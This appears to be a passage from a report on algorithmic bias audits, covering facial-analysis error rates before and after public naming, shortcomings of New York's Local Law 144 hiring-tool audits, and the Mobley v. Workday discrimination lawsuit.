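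| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved greatly in little more than a year, while the two others, Amazon and Kairos, made mistakes at rates close to those of the named companies in the first audit. This suggests that being named made a difference, but it is not conclusive. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and the named companies may already have been working on the problem. They could also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph, so the gains may have been smaller on ordinary pictures.

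No comparable improvement is visible in New York. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a successor for 2024. Reports rarely made clear whether the vendor had changed the tool between audits, so a better ratio could have come from a better product or from different applicants. While the facial analysis audit tested named products on the same pictures and gave readers a simple ranking of competitors, 62 percent of the New York audits did not identify the job, and in 86 percent the researchers could not find when the employer began using the tool.

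Having to publish audit results may also discourage companies from looking for bias. If the law applies, an employer that finds a serious disparity has to publish it, so the employer has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply. DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the lawyers' advice confidential. Such a review might well lead an employer to fix its tool, but the public would see only the audit that follows, and other employers with the same software would not learn about the fault.

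Published audits are even rarer outside the United States and Europe. The audit of Robot Laura is an exception, but the full audit of the Latin American child-welfare model remains unpublished. Auditors in these regions therefore have few local cases to learn from, and a method built around American race categories is little help in checking whether a system overlooks migrant children who have no identification number.

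Publishing audits can put pressure on companies only if readers can find and compare them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a fixed format that software can read, version numbers for tools, and a ban on overwriting old reports. These measures are cheap, but the researchers doubt that even their full list of recommendations would be enough to make the audits effective.

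### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit can uncover evidence that voluntary audits do not. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large supplier of human resources systems. Every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers in federal court in California, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers control their own hiring decisions.

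In July 2024, the judge let the disparate impact claims go forward but dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She accepted that a software company could be liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim together, because they shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on them. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

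The agent theory gives vendors a stronger reason to pay for audits and test their models early, because they may have to defend the results in court. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit rather than the vendor, although only the vendor can see results across all its customers and change the model. The parties to a lawsuit can also demand documents and data that New York's auditors have no right to see.

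The age claim also shows a gap in New York's Local Law 144. The law requires audits for bias by sex and race but not by age or disability, so an employer could have complied fully without learning anything about how its software treated applicants over 40.
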